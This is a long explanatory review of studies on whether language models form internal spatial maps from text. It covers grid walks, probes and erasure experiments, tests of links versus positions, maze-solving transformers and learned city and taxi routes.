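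Lepori and colleagues conclude that the representations are largely inert. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't edit the hidden states, and a model could use a layout and still answer badly. The failure may have a more specific cause if the model relies on induction circuits, which work from the current word. Here the text ends with a marker that opens the reply, so the model must first retrieve the last word of the walk from the user's message. A model with a map would also have to retrieve its current position, so the failure is consistent with either induction circuits or a map.

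### Applying a rule to an inferred grid

The second experiment introduced a task called adaptive world modelling. The model reads a walk and then examples of a rule such as "two steps down", and has to apply the rule to a new word. The prompt never states the rule, and the words are arbitrary, so the examples make sense only in terms of the layout.

Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, adapted this task and published a full item. It uses the names of fruits, with cucumber counted as one, and the rule is "two steps to the right". The lines below show the links that the walk crossed:

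```
peach ---- citrus     apple ---- strawberry
  |          |          |            |
lemon      lime ----- cherry ------ fig
  |          |          |            |
pear       berry ---- cucumber     banana
             |
prune ---- plum ----- tomato         ?
```

The model sees only the sequence of words, not the diagram. It then gets six examples and a question:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| peach | apple |
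| lime | fig |
| citrus | strawberry |
| berry | banana |
| prune | tomato |
| lemon | cherry |
| pear | ? |

The answer is "cucumber". The walk crossed only 16 of the grid's 24 links and reached "pear" only from "lemon", so getting from "pear" to "cucumber" along the known links takes six steps. To see that they are only two steps apart on the grid, a solver has to work out where "pear" belongs. The example with "lemon" and "cherry" helps by placing "lemon" just left of "lime". "Pear" then fits below "lemon" and just left of "berry", and "cucumber" is just right of "berry".

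But a solver can narrow down the answer without knowing the layout. The examples and the question use 13 different words and never repeat one, so a solver who assumes that the answer must be a new word has only three options left: "cucumber", "plum" and a sixteenth word that the walk never reached. Picking one at random would be right a third of the time.

The open models that Lepori and colleagues tested mostly did badly. On the 4 by 4 grid, they reached about 40% for both one-step and two-step rules. One-step rules have another shortcut, which is to name any word that appeared next to the given word in the text:

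| Layout | Accuracy of naming a random neighbour |
|---|---|
| Line of 16 | 53.3% |
| Line of 25 | 52.1% |
| 4 by 4 grid | 33.3% |
| 5 by 5 grid | 31.2% |

On the line of 16, for example, the rule applies to 15 words. The word at the start has only one neighbour, and the other 14 have two each, so the expected score is (1 + 14 × ½)/15, or 53.3%.

The models' 40% is therefore only slightly better than naming a random neighbour on the same grid. The prompt for one-step rules also shows ten of the twelve possible pairs, so guessing only among words not yet used as outputs would score about 59%. Lepori and colleagues give no baseline for two-step rules. On the 4 by 4 grid, these prompts contain six examples, as in the fruit item, so picking one of the three unused words would again score 33%. Neither result is much evidence that the models used the layout.

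Some models could work out a rule from examples and apply it if they were given the layout. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates instead of a walk, these models scored above 75% on the 4 by 4 grid.

Lepori and colleagues also found that the hidden states of the same words reflected the layout less well in the examples than in the walk. Neighbour mixing would produce some of this loss, because a word in an example follows a label or other formatting instead of one of its neighbours. A layout that is clear in the hidden states for the walk can therefore be weak in those for the examples, where the model needs it.

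### Models that reason in writing

In the third experiment, Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason in writing before they answer. Each prompt contained either a 1,500-word walk or 1,500 pairs. Many of these models did much better than the open models, and some had partial success with one-step and two-step rules on lines. Their accuracy collapsed on grids.

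The two Gemini models made almost no errors when the prompt stated the coordinates, so they too could infer the rules. Lepori and colleagues then asked them to describe the structure behind a walk, and counted as correct any answer that mentioned a grid of the right size. Both models did fairly well but not perfectly, even though they didn't have to place any words. Telling models the size of the grid, and that the examples mapped one position to another, raised their scores on the rules, but they still made errors.

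The walks were long enough to contain all the information the models needed. A model could in principle solve the problem in writing by listing every word's neighbours, finding the four corners (the only words with two neighbours) and filling in the rest. GPT-5's failure on grids is therefore as much evidence about its written reasoning as about any map in its hidden states.

More reasoning didn't always help, either. Limiting Gemini 2.5 Pro to 128 tokens of reasoning often lowered its scores, but Gemini 2.5 Flash often did better with no reasoning, especially when it had to predict the next word on a line. Lepori and colleagues speculate that in those cases Flash relied on its hidden states instead of faulty written reasoning. If so, Flash could use the information in its hidden states for that task.

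All of these models are from 2025. GPT-5 was about a year old when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-6, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra*. There seem to be no published scores on this task for later models that could reason at length. Models improved so much on other layout problems between 2025 and 2026 that the finding of a collapse on grids may well be out of date.

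### Showing the model solved problems first

Matsutani and colleagues tested newer models, but without long reasoning. To test whether a model could learn to use an inferred layout by seeing other problems of the same kind, they put up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with its own walk, examples of the rule and correct answer. The fruits were in different places in each problem, so the model couldn't copy an answer from an earlier one.

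The rule was always two steps to the right. The layouts were square grids of 4 by 4, 5 by 5 and 3 by 5, a triangular grid, and a torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges join up. The walks had only 48 to 80 words. The nine models included three sizes of Qwen3 and the closed models Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6.1 Terra is from October 2026, the date of OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

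Solved problems raised accuracy, though the gains levelled off as more were added. They helped even when their layouts had a different shape from the one in the question. With 32 solved problems, GPT-6.1 Terra scored above 80%.

A model could improve this way just by learning from the solved 4 by 4 grids that the answer is a word the examples haven't used. To check for this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the walk in the question, which removes the information about which words are neighbours. The Qwen3 models did almost as well with the shuffled walk, so most of their improvement seems to have come from elimination and not from the layout.

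The closed models did clearly worse when the walk was shuffled, so they must have been using the order of the words. A second check covered only answers among the three unused words, where guessing would score 33%. When given solved problems, the models scored above that, slightly for Llama 3.2 3B and by much more for the closed models. They had evidently learned something about which places were connected, though they might have chosen the right word from individual links alone.

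### Erasing the layout from the hidden states

Matsutani and colleagues then examined the open models for changes in how they represented the layout. Their probe maps each word's hidden state to a point z, usually in two dimensions, and estimates the probability that words u and v are neighbours from the distance between their points:

p = σ(β − ‖zᵤ − zᵥ‖²)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant fitted along with the probe. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a pair of neighbours above a pair that aren't neighbours, so guessing scores 0.5. In layer 20 of Qwen3 4B, the probe scored 0.78 on the 4 by 4 grid without solved problems and 0.76 with 16 of them, so the solved problems hadn't made the layout any clearer.

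The solved problems had changed which directions in the hidden states carried the layout. Matsutani and colleagues measured the overlap between the planes that different probes found, on a scale from 0 for perpendicular planes to 1 for identical ones. In the last layer, the planes found with no solved problems and with 16 had an overlap of only 0.19, while those found with 16 and with 32 had an overlap of 0.88. The words in the examples of the rule also came to reflect the layout better, which is encouraging because Lepori and colleagues had found a loss there. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that the layout moves to directions that the model can read more easily. Moving it there artificially, without any solved problems, would test whether the move itself helps.

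Instead, they tested whether the model depended on the layout by erasing it. They removed the probe's directions from the hidden states of the words in the walk, trained a new probe, removed its directions too, and continued for 20 rounds. As a control, they made equally large changes in random directions perpendicular to the probe's. The table shows how much each change lowered the logarithm of the correct answer's probability on the 4 by 4 grid:

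| Model | No solved problems, layout erased | No solved problems, control | 16 solved problems, layout erased | 16 solved problems, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Matsutani and colleagues subtracted the control's effect from the effect of erasing the layout, and compared the results with and without solved problems. For Qwen3 4B, this gives:

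(0.106 − 0.052) − (0.117 − 0.221) = 0.158

The difference was positive for all 15 combinations of model and layout, and statistically significant for 12. The researchers conclude that solved problems make the model use the layout more, though still only partly.

However, erasing the layout did about as much damage to Qwen3 4B with solved problems as without them. The difference comes mostly from the control, which did much less damage once the model had seen solved problems. The control's effect also shrank in all 15 combinations, while the effect of erasing the layout shrank in seven and grew in eight. A simpler comparison still gives the conclusion some support, because erasing the layout did more damage than the control in nine of the 15 combinations with solved problems and in only one without them.

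The effects are also small. A drop of 0.106 means the correct answer lost about 10% of its probability. These effects may understate the layout's role because the erasure was incomplete. A new probe in layer 20 of Qwen3 4B still scored 0.68 after 20 rounds. But the erased directions may also help the model tell the fruits apart, as in Ransome's experiment, and erasing random directions of the same size doesn't rule that out.

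The two kinds of evidence also don't cover the same models. The table covers Qwen3 models, which did nearly as well when the walk was shuffled. The closed models benefited much more from the real walk, but outside researchers can't access their hidden states.

### Does this overturn the earlier result?

The later study mostly shows when the earlier result holds. Without solved problems, its models also did poorly, even though a probe could read the layout. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar by putting three practice problems in the prompt, and found little benefit. But each practice problem gave only three examples of the rule, on a 5 by 5 grid, and their models were older.

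The closed models' results rule out the strongest reading of the earlier study, that language models can use what they learn from a walk only to continue that walk. Lepori and colleagues define deployability relative to a context, so the same layout can be inert when a model is first given a question and deployable after the model has been given similar questions with their answers.

Needing those answers first is still a serious limitation, because a person with a map of a town can find a place two blocks east of the station without first being shown how in sixteen other towns.

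## Does the model store coordinates or separate links?

How easily a model can put a layout to new uses may depend on the form in which it holds it. It could give every object a position while it reads the description, or it could keep each stated link and combine links only when a question calls for it. For the example layout, that would mean:

| Object | Stored as a position | Stored as a link |
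|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 0) | starting point |
| bell | (1, 0) | one step east of the apple |
| cup | (2, 0) | one step east of the bell |
| drum | (2, 1) | one step north of the cup |
| egg | (1, 1) | one step west of the drum |

A model that stores separate links can use them to add up coordinates when asked. Correct answers therefore don't show whether a model stores coordinates or links, but the two forms leave different traces inside the model.

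If the model stores positions, a probe could read the egg's location before the model processes any question, and that location would depend on every earlier move. If it stores separate links instead, the egg's hidden state would reflect only that the egg is west of the drum, wherever the drum is. An and colleagues' probes for position don't show which the model stores, because clues in the prompt could explain their scores.

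Long chains should also require more computation if the model stores links. To place the egg relative to the apple, a model that stores coordinates does one subtraction, (1, 1) − (0, 0), while a model that stores links has to find and add four links. A model that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers for this.

Editing shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a researcher changes one stored item so that the bell is north of the apple instead of east:

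| Question | Original answer | After editing the bell's position | After editing the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the bell relative to the apple? | east | north | north |
| Where is the cup relative to the bell? | east | south-east | east |
| Where is the egg relative to the apple? | north-east | north-east | north |

Changing the bell's coordinates moves only the bell, so its relation to the cup changes. Changing the link that places the bell also moves the cup, drum and egg, because the other links stay the same.

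Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, for facts that a network memorises in its weights during training. A lookup table of links gives precise answers about stated pairs, but learning to chain many lookups should be very hard. If the network instead arranges all the items in one geometry, it can estimate the relation between distant items in a single step, though less precisely. They found this kind of geometry in networks trained on the links of a graph. A model may store a layout described in a prompt differently, because it reads the prompt once and its weights don't change.

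### Combining two stated relations

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested whether models store relations stated in a prompt as coordinates or as separate links. Each text gave two relations among three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model then had to answer a question about a relation the text implied, in one word and without written reasoning.

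The 14 tasks included family trees, company ranks, comparisons of age and height, and genes that activate or repress each other. Three were spatial, describing places as east or west, north or south, or ahead of or behind one another. For example, if the library is east of the museum and the museum is east of the station, is the station west of the library?

Qin and colleagues tested 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Those with more than about ten billion reliably inferred the unstated relations in most of the tasks. They did just as well when random three-letter strings replaced familiar names, so they weren't relying on associations with those names.

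To find out how the models did this, Qin and colleagues ran experiments they call mosaic experiments. They recorded a model's hidden states for two or more texts, combined parts of them, and had the model answer questions from the combination. In one experiment, a second text described Daisy, Eve and Fiona as related in the same way as Alice, Beth and Carol. The researchers replaced the states at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve".

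If those states had carried the fact that Eve is Daisy's daughter, the model should have treated Daisy as Eve's mother. Instead it treated Alice as her mother and Carol as her daughter. Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family, which suggests that the model represents a name separately from the role that the name fills. Qin and colleagues propose that the two parts simply add:

h(name, role) ≈ n(name) + r(role)

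They tested this by subtracting a person's states in the first role from the same person's states in the last role. The name part should cancel, leaving the difference between the roles. Adding this difference to Alice's states and subtracting it from Carol's made the model answer as if the two had swapped places.

This worked in most tasks, but Qin and colleagues list the three spatial tasks as examples of exceptions. They suspect that the edit missed a second copy of the information, stored at later words. Whatever the reason, the evidence for this simple addition is weakest for spatial relations.

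### Links or positions?

Another mosaic experiment compared the two forms of storage. The researchers used two texts that differed only in the first relation, then took the hidden states for the second relation and the last name from the other text. If those states hold only the last link, the swap should make no difference, because that link is the same in both texts. If they hold a position worked out from everything before, the answer should follow the other text:

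| Task | Original text | Other text | Answer if the model stores links | Answer if it stores positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Alice has daughter Beth, who has daughter Carol | Alice has mother Beth, who has daughter Carol | Carol is Alice's granddaughter | Carol is Alice's sister |
| Exact ages | Alice is a year older than Beth, who is a year older than Carol | Alice is a year younger than Beth, who is a year older than Carol | Alice is two years older than Carol | they are the same age |
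| East and west | the library is east of the museum, which is east of the station | the library is west of the museum, which is east of the station | the library is east of the station | can't be determined |

The answers generally followed the original text, as we would expect if the models store separate links. Qin and colleagues found similar patterns across models and tasks, and concluded that models mostly store links and combine them afterwards.

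The spatial version is a weaker test than the family version. In its other text, the library and the station are both west of the museum at unknown distances, so there is no definite position to carry over. The models also didn't reliably answer "Unknown" when a text of this kind didn't determine a relation. The exact ages are closer to a grid because every step has a known length and both predictions are definite, but they involve only one dimension.

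There were also exceptions. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two family texts, Gemma 3 27B followed the other text on some questions, as if it had already computed that Carol was Alice's granddaughter, but it followed the original text on another question about the same mosaic. In Llama 3.1 70B, the states at the second relation word reflected both relations, while those at the last name mainly reflected the latest one. Qin and colleagues suggest that both kinds of information may be available, but they don't yet know why a model uses one or the other.

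### False memories

The model still has to find the role that goes with a name, and the name that goes with a role. Attention heads do this kind of retrieval with keys and values, which the model computes from each token's hidden state. A token's key helps determine whether a head retrieves from that token, and its value is the information the head retrieves.

Qin and colleagues removed information about names from most keys and values by replacing them with averages over many names. The model could still answer when this information remained only in the keys of earlier layers and the values of later ones, but not with the reverse arrangement. It evidently first finds the role that belongs to a name, and later finds the name that belongs to the answer's role. In Gemma 3 27B, about 200 keys and values, or 1% of the total, were enough to answer the family questions, though the rest were sometimes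 enough too.

The researchers then replaced selected values at "Alice" with the corresponding values at "Daisy". The model now named Daisy as Beth's mother, but it still named Beth as Alice's daughter. The edit had changed the answer in only one direction, and no consistent family tree fits both answers.

This is good causal evidence about how the model retrieves names. It is weaker evidence about links and positions, because the edit changed the name attached to a role but not the relations between roles. In the example layout, this would be like relabelling the bell without moving it. The contradiction also appeared only after the edit, so it doesn't show that the model's original representation was inconsistent.

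### Can a set of links be a map?

Qin and colleagues still call this organisation analogous to a cognitive map, because the model separates the structure of a situation from the names in it and can therefore apply the same structure to new names immediately. Several theories of the hippocampus, the part of the brain where researchers first found place cells, propose a similar separation between the structure of an environment and what an animal senses there. The model can also answer several questions from the same stored relations.

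A critic could object that this is a map only in a loose sense. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, O'Keefe and Nadel required a cognitive map to be Euclidean and centred on the world instead of the observer, among other things. By that standard, a model that doesn't place things in one coordinate system has no map.

People may not meet this standard either. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) had volunteers walk through a virtual hedge maze for ten minutes and then find their way between objects in it. On successful trials, 63% of the ordinary routes and 90% of the detours were ones they had never walked. The volunteers also tended to choose the shorter of two routes that passed through the same number of junctions, so they knew something about distances.

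But in an earlier experiment with the same maze, people who tried to walk straight to an object were off by about 70 degrees on average, compared with 90 for guessing. Chrastil and Warren conclude that people mainly learn a labelled graph, a network of places with rough local distances and angles that don't have to fit together into one consistent map. A list of links such as "one step east" is a graph of this kind.

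Other researchers use "map" more broadly too. *Metric information in cognitive maps* (2023) counts a representation as a map, whether it uses coordinates or a graph, if it combines known places and routes so that an animal can infer new routes and shortcuts. *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents* (2025) reports that people rely on a mix of directions to the goal and knowledge of which places connect.

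Links can therefore be enough for an internal spatial map if the model uses them to answer many kinds of question. The critic's stronger objection is that two links are very little evidence of such a map. Qin and colleagues' models had to combine only two neighbouring sentences, whereas Chrastil and Warren's volunteers had to join many corridors into routes they had never taken.

### Finding a fact by its place in the text

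A model that stores separate links needs a way to find the right one. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that the model uses the order in which the text states the links. Zhou gave Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and measured how the hidden state at the end of the prompt changed when the question was about Bob instead of Alice.

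The change was nearly the same for new names, with an average cosine of about 0.9 to the usual direction. When Zhou reversed the two sentences, the change pointed almost the opposite way, with cosines from −0.82 to −0.93. The direction therefore seems to represent going from the first fact to the second, whoever the facts are about.

Zhou then steered the models with such directions. In a list of four facts, adding the direction from the first fact to the second should make a model asked about the first person give the second person's food. Across all pairs of positions, this worked in 84% of cases for Qwen, 54% for Gemma and 36% for Llama, and almost never with random directions. Each new list had its own names and foods, so the added vector can't just have made a particular word more likely. That possibility was the main problem with earlier steering studies.

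The model tracks each fact's position in the order, rather than each name's. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear," Carol is the third person named but belongs to the second fact. In at least 96% of such cases, the hidden state was closer to the typical state for the fact's position than to the typical state for the name's position.

For layouts, this suggests that two descriptions of the same arrangement could leave a model in different internal states. Moving the egg's link from last to first in the text would not change the egg's coordinates, but a question about the egg would lead the model to the first fact instead of the fourth. In one of Zhou's tests with rearranged facts, steering Qwen by the old order worked in 9% of cases, compared with 70% for the new order.

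In longer lists, the states for later facts were closer together, and steering became less reliable. Steering Qwen worked 76% of the time with four facts and 34% with eight, and it worked best on the first fact. If models also confuse neighbouring facts when they follow a chain without steering, links stated in the middle of a long description should be the easiest to miss. Zhou's results don't establish this, because the unedited models answered nearly all the questions correctly in the tests with four facts.

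Zhou's facts were also unrelated. Knowing what Alice eats doesn't help work out what Carol eats, so building a common layout would not have helped the model. It could find a sentence by its place in the order and still read a coordinate there that had already been worked out. Zhou leaves it to later work to study reasoning that combines several facts.

The study raises the question of whether the roles in Qin and colleagues' experiments reflect only the order in which people are mentioned. Their texts always introduced the three people in the same order, from one end of the chain to the other, so what they call Beth's role in the family could be a label for "the second person mentioned". They ruled out labels based on a word's exact position, but not this one. Putting "Beth has daughter Carol" before "Alice has daughter Beth" would distinguish between the two explanations.

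### Orders, rings and trees set by the prompt

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) found a global shape in hidden states, which at first seems to favour stored positions. They told models that the days of the week now followed a scrambled order, such as one starting with Wednesday and then Monday, and that the last day led back to the first. They asked questions about each day and averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

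To see which order the states reflected, they compared the differences between the averages with the distances around a ring. For N items, the distance between those in places i and j is

d(i, j) = min(|i − j|, N − |i − j|)

so the first and last of seven days are one step apart. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that days further apart on the ring always have more different hidden states. The table gives this correlation for the new order and the ordinary week. The last two columns come from an activation patching test, and give the share of answers that followed the new order when the prompt scrambled the week, and the ordinary order when it did not.

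| Model | Match with new order | Match with ordinary week | Patching, new order | Patching, ordinary week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 73% | 100% |

In the larger models, the new order replaced the ordinary week. Park and colleagues found that the ordinary week still dominated after a model read examples from a new ring. Stating the order outright may therefore have a stronger effect than giving examples, but the results could also differ because David and Fomin read the states at a different point.

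The prompt could also change the kind of structure. When it arranged the days in a tree, their hidden states grouped by level and no longer formed a ring. The states of arbitrary nouns arranged in a tree also grouped by level. But in these trees, the states of a parent and its child differed the most, even though the two are directly linked. The states reflected how far down the tree a word was, and David and Fomin don't claim that the states preserve the distances between words in the tree.

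In the patching test, the researchers replaced the model's hidden state for the day in the question with its hidden state for another day. If the question was which day comes after Monday and the new state came from Friday, the larger models named the day after Friday, using the scrambled order if the prompt gave one and the ordinary order otherwise.

The result rules out a fixed table of successors in the model's weights, but not a search through the prompt. A model could pass the test without using a ring by finding Friday in the stated list and reading off the next entry. David and Fomin acknowledge that they showed which day the model uses, but not that the ring-shaped directions carry the information that determines the answer.

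David and Fomin's own table suggests that a model can name the next day without a clear ring. Qwen 3.5 9B followed the new order in 89% of patched answers, though its hidden states matched the ordinary week much better than the new one. The comparison isn't exact, because in the smaller models patching worked only in early layers, while they measured the ring in a later one.

The timing is also consistent with the model storing separate links. At the word for the day, the hidden states still followed the order of the ordinary week, and the new order appeared only by the end of the sentence. A model that looked up a day's neighbours in the list at that point could produce part of the ring by neighbour mixing, as in graph tracing.

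The larger models' mistakes fit this explanation. They always named the next day correctly, but did worse when asked for days further ahead. Over questions of one to six steps, Gemma 4 31B scored 57% and Qwen 3.5 27B scored 44% when they answered immediately. When the prompt had them write out each step, they scored 100% and 99%. Both models could count several steps ahead in the ordinary week almost perfectly without writing out the steps, so they evidently didn't handle the new ring the way they handled the one they had learned in training.

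### Testing the two forms on a grid

All three studies are consistent with a model that stores the stated relations separately and looks up the ones it needs. Qin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence, and Zhou describes a way for the model to find each fact. David and Fomin's models had trouble as soon as they had to take more than one step without writing the steps out.

These results reveal little about two-dimensional layouts, where a model has to combine two directions and recognise when different routes lead to the same place. Qin and colleagues' spatial tasks lie along a single line, and Zhou's facts have no layout. David and Fomin, however, described grids of nine words using "right of" and "below". The hidden states in Gemma 4 31B had a correlation of 0.43 with distances on a grid of arbitrary words, and matched the grid better than a line. But the reported patching tests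 cover only the days and months, so they don't show whether the model used the grid.

Qin and colleagues' method would work on the example layout. A researcher could write a second description in which the bell is north of the apple, with all the later moves unchanged, and take the hidden states for the cup, drum and egg from that text:

| Question | If the model stores links | If it stores positions |
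|---|---|---|
| Where is the egg relative to the apple? | north-east | north |
| Where is the egg relative to the bell? | north | north-west |
| What is one step south of the egg? | the bell | nothing |

The second row is especially useful because the egg is directly north of the bell in both original texts. If the model answered "north-west", it could not have copied the relation from either text and must have compared a position from one with a position from the other.

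## Do models trained on routes and local descriptions learn a map?

A general language model is trained on far more text than anyone can check, so researchers can't be sure that a test question doesn't resemble something in its training data. Some avoid this problem by training their own model on navigation text. They then know every route in the training data, and they can leave out particular routes or relations and test the model on those. They can also train two copies on different kinds of route and compare them. But most of these models are small and trained on only one task, so the results may not hold for models like GPT or Gemini.

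### Sixteen places with new names

For *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI design with 12 layers, on one million grids of 4 by 4 places. The places in each grid had new two-letter names, and the text alternated these names with moves, as in "aq EAST px SOUTH". The model could learn the grid's fixed size during training, but it had to infer each name's position from the prompt.

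One version learned to continue random walks of 120 steps by predicting the next direction and place. Another read a walk that visited each of the 16 places once and learned to write the shortest path between two of them. A third started as a copy of the second and was trained further to find shortest paths after random walks of 10 to 50 steps.

The random-walk model was very good at loop closure. Given "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", it could name "aa", though the text never linked "dd" to "aa". It also made no mistakes when a walk went through every place on the grid before returning to the start. Copying earlier moves can't explain these results. A model could pass these tests by repeating the first name in the text, which is always the answer, but training on random walks seems unlikely to teach it to do that.

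A linear probe recovered the places' coordinates from the hidden states with an R² of 0.15 in layer 1 and about 0.93 by layer 8. If walks can start anywhere on the grid, a running tally of moves could not reach 0.93, because it gives only the distance from the start in each direction. On a long walk, the R² would be only about 0.5. To do better, the model has to work out where the edges of the grid are.

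Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the probe's directions for the two coordinates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −0.04. They took this as a sign of a Cartesian coordinate system, but it is no evidence either way, because hidden states in GPT-2 small have 768 numbers, and the cosine of two random vectors with that many entries typically has a magnitude of about 0.04 (1/√768).

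To find the layer at which the model stops needing the moves in the text, they set the hidden states of every direction word except the last to zero at a single layer and left the place names unchanged. For a step out and back, the model no longer needed the earlier directions from layer 2 onward. For loops of 4 to 12 steps, accuracy was near zero when they removed the directions at early layers and 100% at layer 8 or later. They conclude that by layer 8 the model has an internal map that no longer depends on the directions.

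The timing matches the probe's, but the model also gives its answer at the last direction word, whose hidden state may already contain that answer by layer 8. The experiment therefore shows when the model has finished processing the directions, but not what it has turned them into.

The shortest-path models recovered only gradually and kept depending on direction words through all 12 layers. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that these models keep adding up moves and never form a stable map. The task may partly explain the difference, since planning a path takes more work than naming one place, and the model may have to draw on the text for longer.

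The original shortest-path model scored 100% on the task it was trained on. On a 5 by 5 grid, it found only 3.6% of the paths from one edge to the opposite edge, which take four steps in the same direction, one more than fits on the training grid. The version given further training after random walks found 78%, although it depended on direction words just as much, so this dependence can't explain why the original did so poorly on the larger grid. A simpler explanation may be that the original was trained only on walks of 16 places, as it scored 0% when given walks of other lengths.

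The evidence that the random-walk model switched from a shortcut to a map is also less clear than it looks. Early in a walk, the model tended to go back the way it had come, and it did so less as the text got longer. A reader who understood the grid perfectly would do the same, because after one move east, west is certain to be possible, while north might lead off the grid.

### Mazes given as lists of links

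Mazes allow a similar test, except that the links change from one prompt to the next instead of the names. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mazes written as text. Each text listed the links between cells in random order, then gave a start, a goal and the shortest path.

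Ivanitskiy and colleagues' best model reached the goal in 99% of new 6 by 6 mazes, but it did so without going through a wall in only 84%. Linear probes recovered most of the maze from a single hidden state, the one just before the path began. The text states every link outright, so decoding the links is weak evidence of a map, though it is notable that one hidden state holds so many. During training, the maze became easier to decode at about the time the model's answers improved, which the researchers treat as only suggestive evidence that the model used the information the probes found.

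Better causal evidence came from Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. They found first-layer attention heads that combine the two cells of each link at the semicolon that follows it, and used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual links. When they switched on the feature for a missing link, the model could send its path through an opening the text never mentioned. This worked in 35% of cases in one of their two models. Switching features off was less effective, perhaps because later layers could still read the names of the two cells.

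The models evidently use links from a description to plan a route. They seem to store these as separate links, as the general models did in experiments by Qin and colleagues. The model with the 35% success rate also failed on texts that listed more links than its training mazes had, yet it could handle an extra link when Spies and colleagues added it to the hidden states. Its failures on longer texts therefore came at least partly from trouble reading them, rather than from an inability to represent more links.

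### A city learned from distances and routes

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, further trained Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small general model. They invented a city 100 km across, with a road every kilometre in both directions and 1,024 named places. The first stage of training used sentences that gave the distance and compass bearing from one place to another. After training on about 80% of the pairs, the model's average error on the remaining pairs was 0.11% for distance and 0.79% for bearing. With 40% of the pairs, the errors were 2.63% and 5.36%.

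The training text contained far more information than is needed to calculate the city's layout. One exact distance and bearing fixes a place relative to another, so 1,023 well-chosen pairs would fix the whole city. For the model trained on 80% of the pairs, the training text included about 419,000.

After the training, a small neural network used as a probe could locate places it had not been fitted on with an average error of 1.2 km, down from 39 km before the training. A linear probe had an average error of 5 km. The text never gave coordinates, so the model must have derived something equivalent from the distances and bearings.

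However, one model gave better answers even though its coordinates could be decoded less accurately. In another version of the experiment, Xia and colleagues trained the model on questions and scored only its answers during training. Its error on distances between unseen pairs fell to 0.003%, while the probe's average error rose to 23 km. They conclude that a model doesn't strictly need well-organised positions to predict relations.

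The probe may have read the wrong layer, though. It read the last layer's hidden state for a place name, which the model uses only to predict the word right after that name. To answer a question later in the text, the model uses the name's hidden states in earlier layers. The model trained on answers could have had accurate coordinates there.

The second stage of training used descriptions of shortest routes. Xia and colleagues held back 200 places and tested the model on routes between them:

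| Training before the test | Exact shortest paths | Average error at the end of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Distances, then routes that joined these places to others | 84% | 0.5 km |
| Distances, then routes that never involved these places | 0% | 10.2 km |
| Only routes that never involved these places | 0% | 49.8 km |

The error in the last row is about as large as guessing would give, since two random points in a square of this size are 52 km apart on average. The second row is the study's best evidence that the model had something like a map. The model had learned where these places were from one kind of sentence and could use that knowledge for another task, though not accurately enough to produce a correct route.

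The model recovered poorly from changes to its route. Xia and colleagues altered one step in routes it had described correctly, then let it continue. The next road it chose was valid in 12% of cases after they changed the road, 59% after they changed the distance and 44% after they reversed the direction. It did better at points where the training routes often turned. The researchers infer that its knowledge of the road network is fragmented.

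An imprecise map would also cause errors here. With a road every kilometre, the model has to track its position to within a few hundred metres to name the right one, and even on unaltered routes the probe's average error for the current position was 3 km. But imprecision alone wouldn't explain why the model ended up an average of 56 km from the goal after a reversed step. If the model carried on with the original route, reversing a 28 km step would produce exactly that error.

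### Taxi routes in Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that a model can give good directions despite having learned a bad map. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. Each text gives a start and a destination, followed by moves in eight compass directions. One model learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

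The models scored almost perfectly on ordinary measures. Nearly all of their top choices for the next move were legal, and the shortest-path model found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But many intersections allow the same moves, so a model can choose a legal move without tracking its location.

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, implies that in the simplest description of a system like this street map, any two different states differ in which sequences of moves can follow. The difference may appear only after several moves. They based two measures on this result.

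Compression tests whether a model treats two routes alike when they lead to the same state, meaning the same current position and destination. In the example layout, "east" and "east, east, north, west, south" both lead from the apple to the bell. After either route, the model should accept a move north and reject a move south. For the taxi models, Vafa and colleagues generated 30 continuations after one route and checked whether every move in them also had a probability above 1% after the other route. If any move failed, the pair scored zero.

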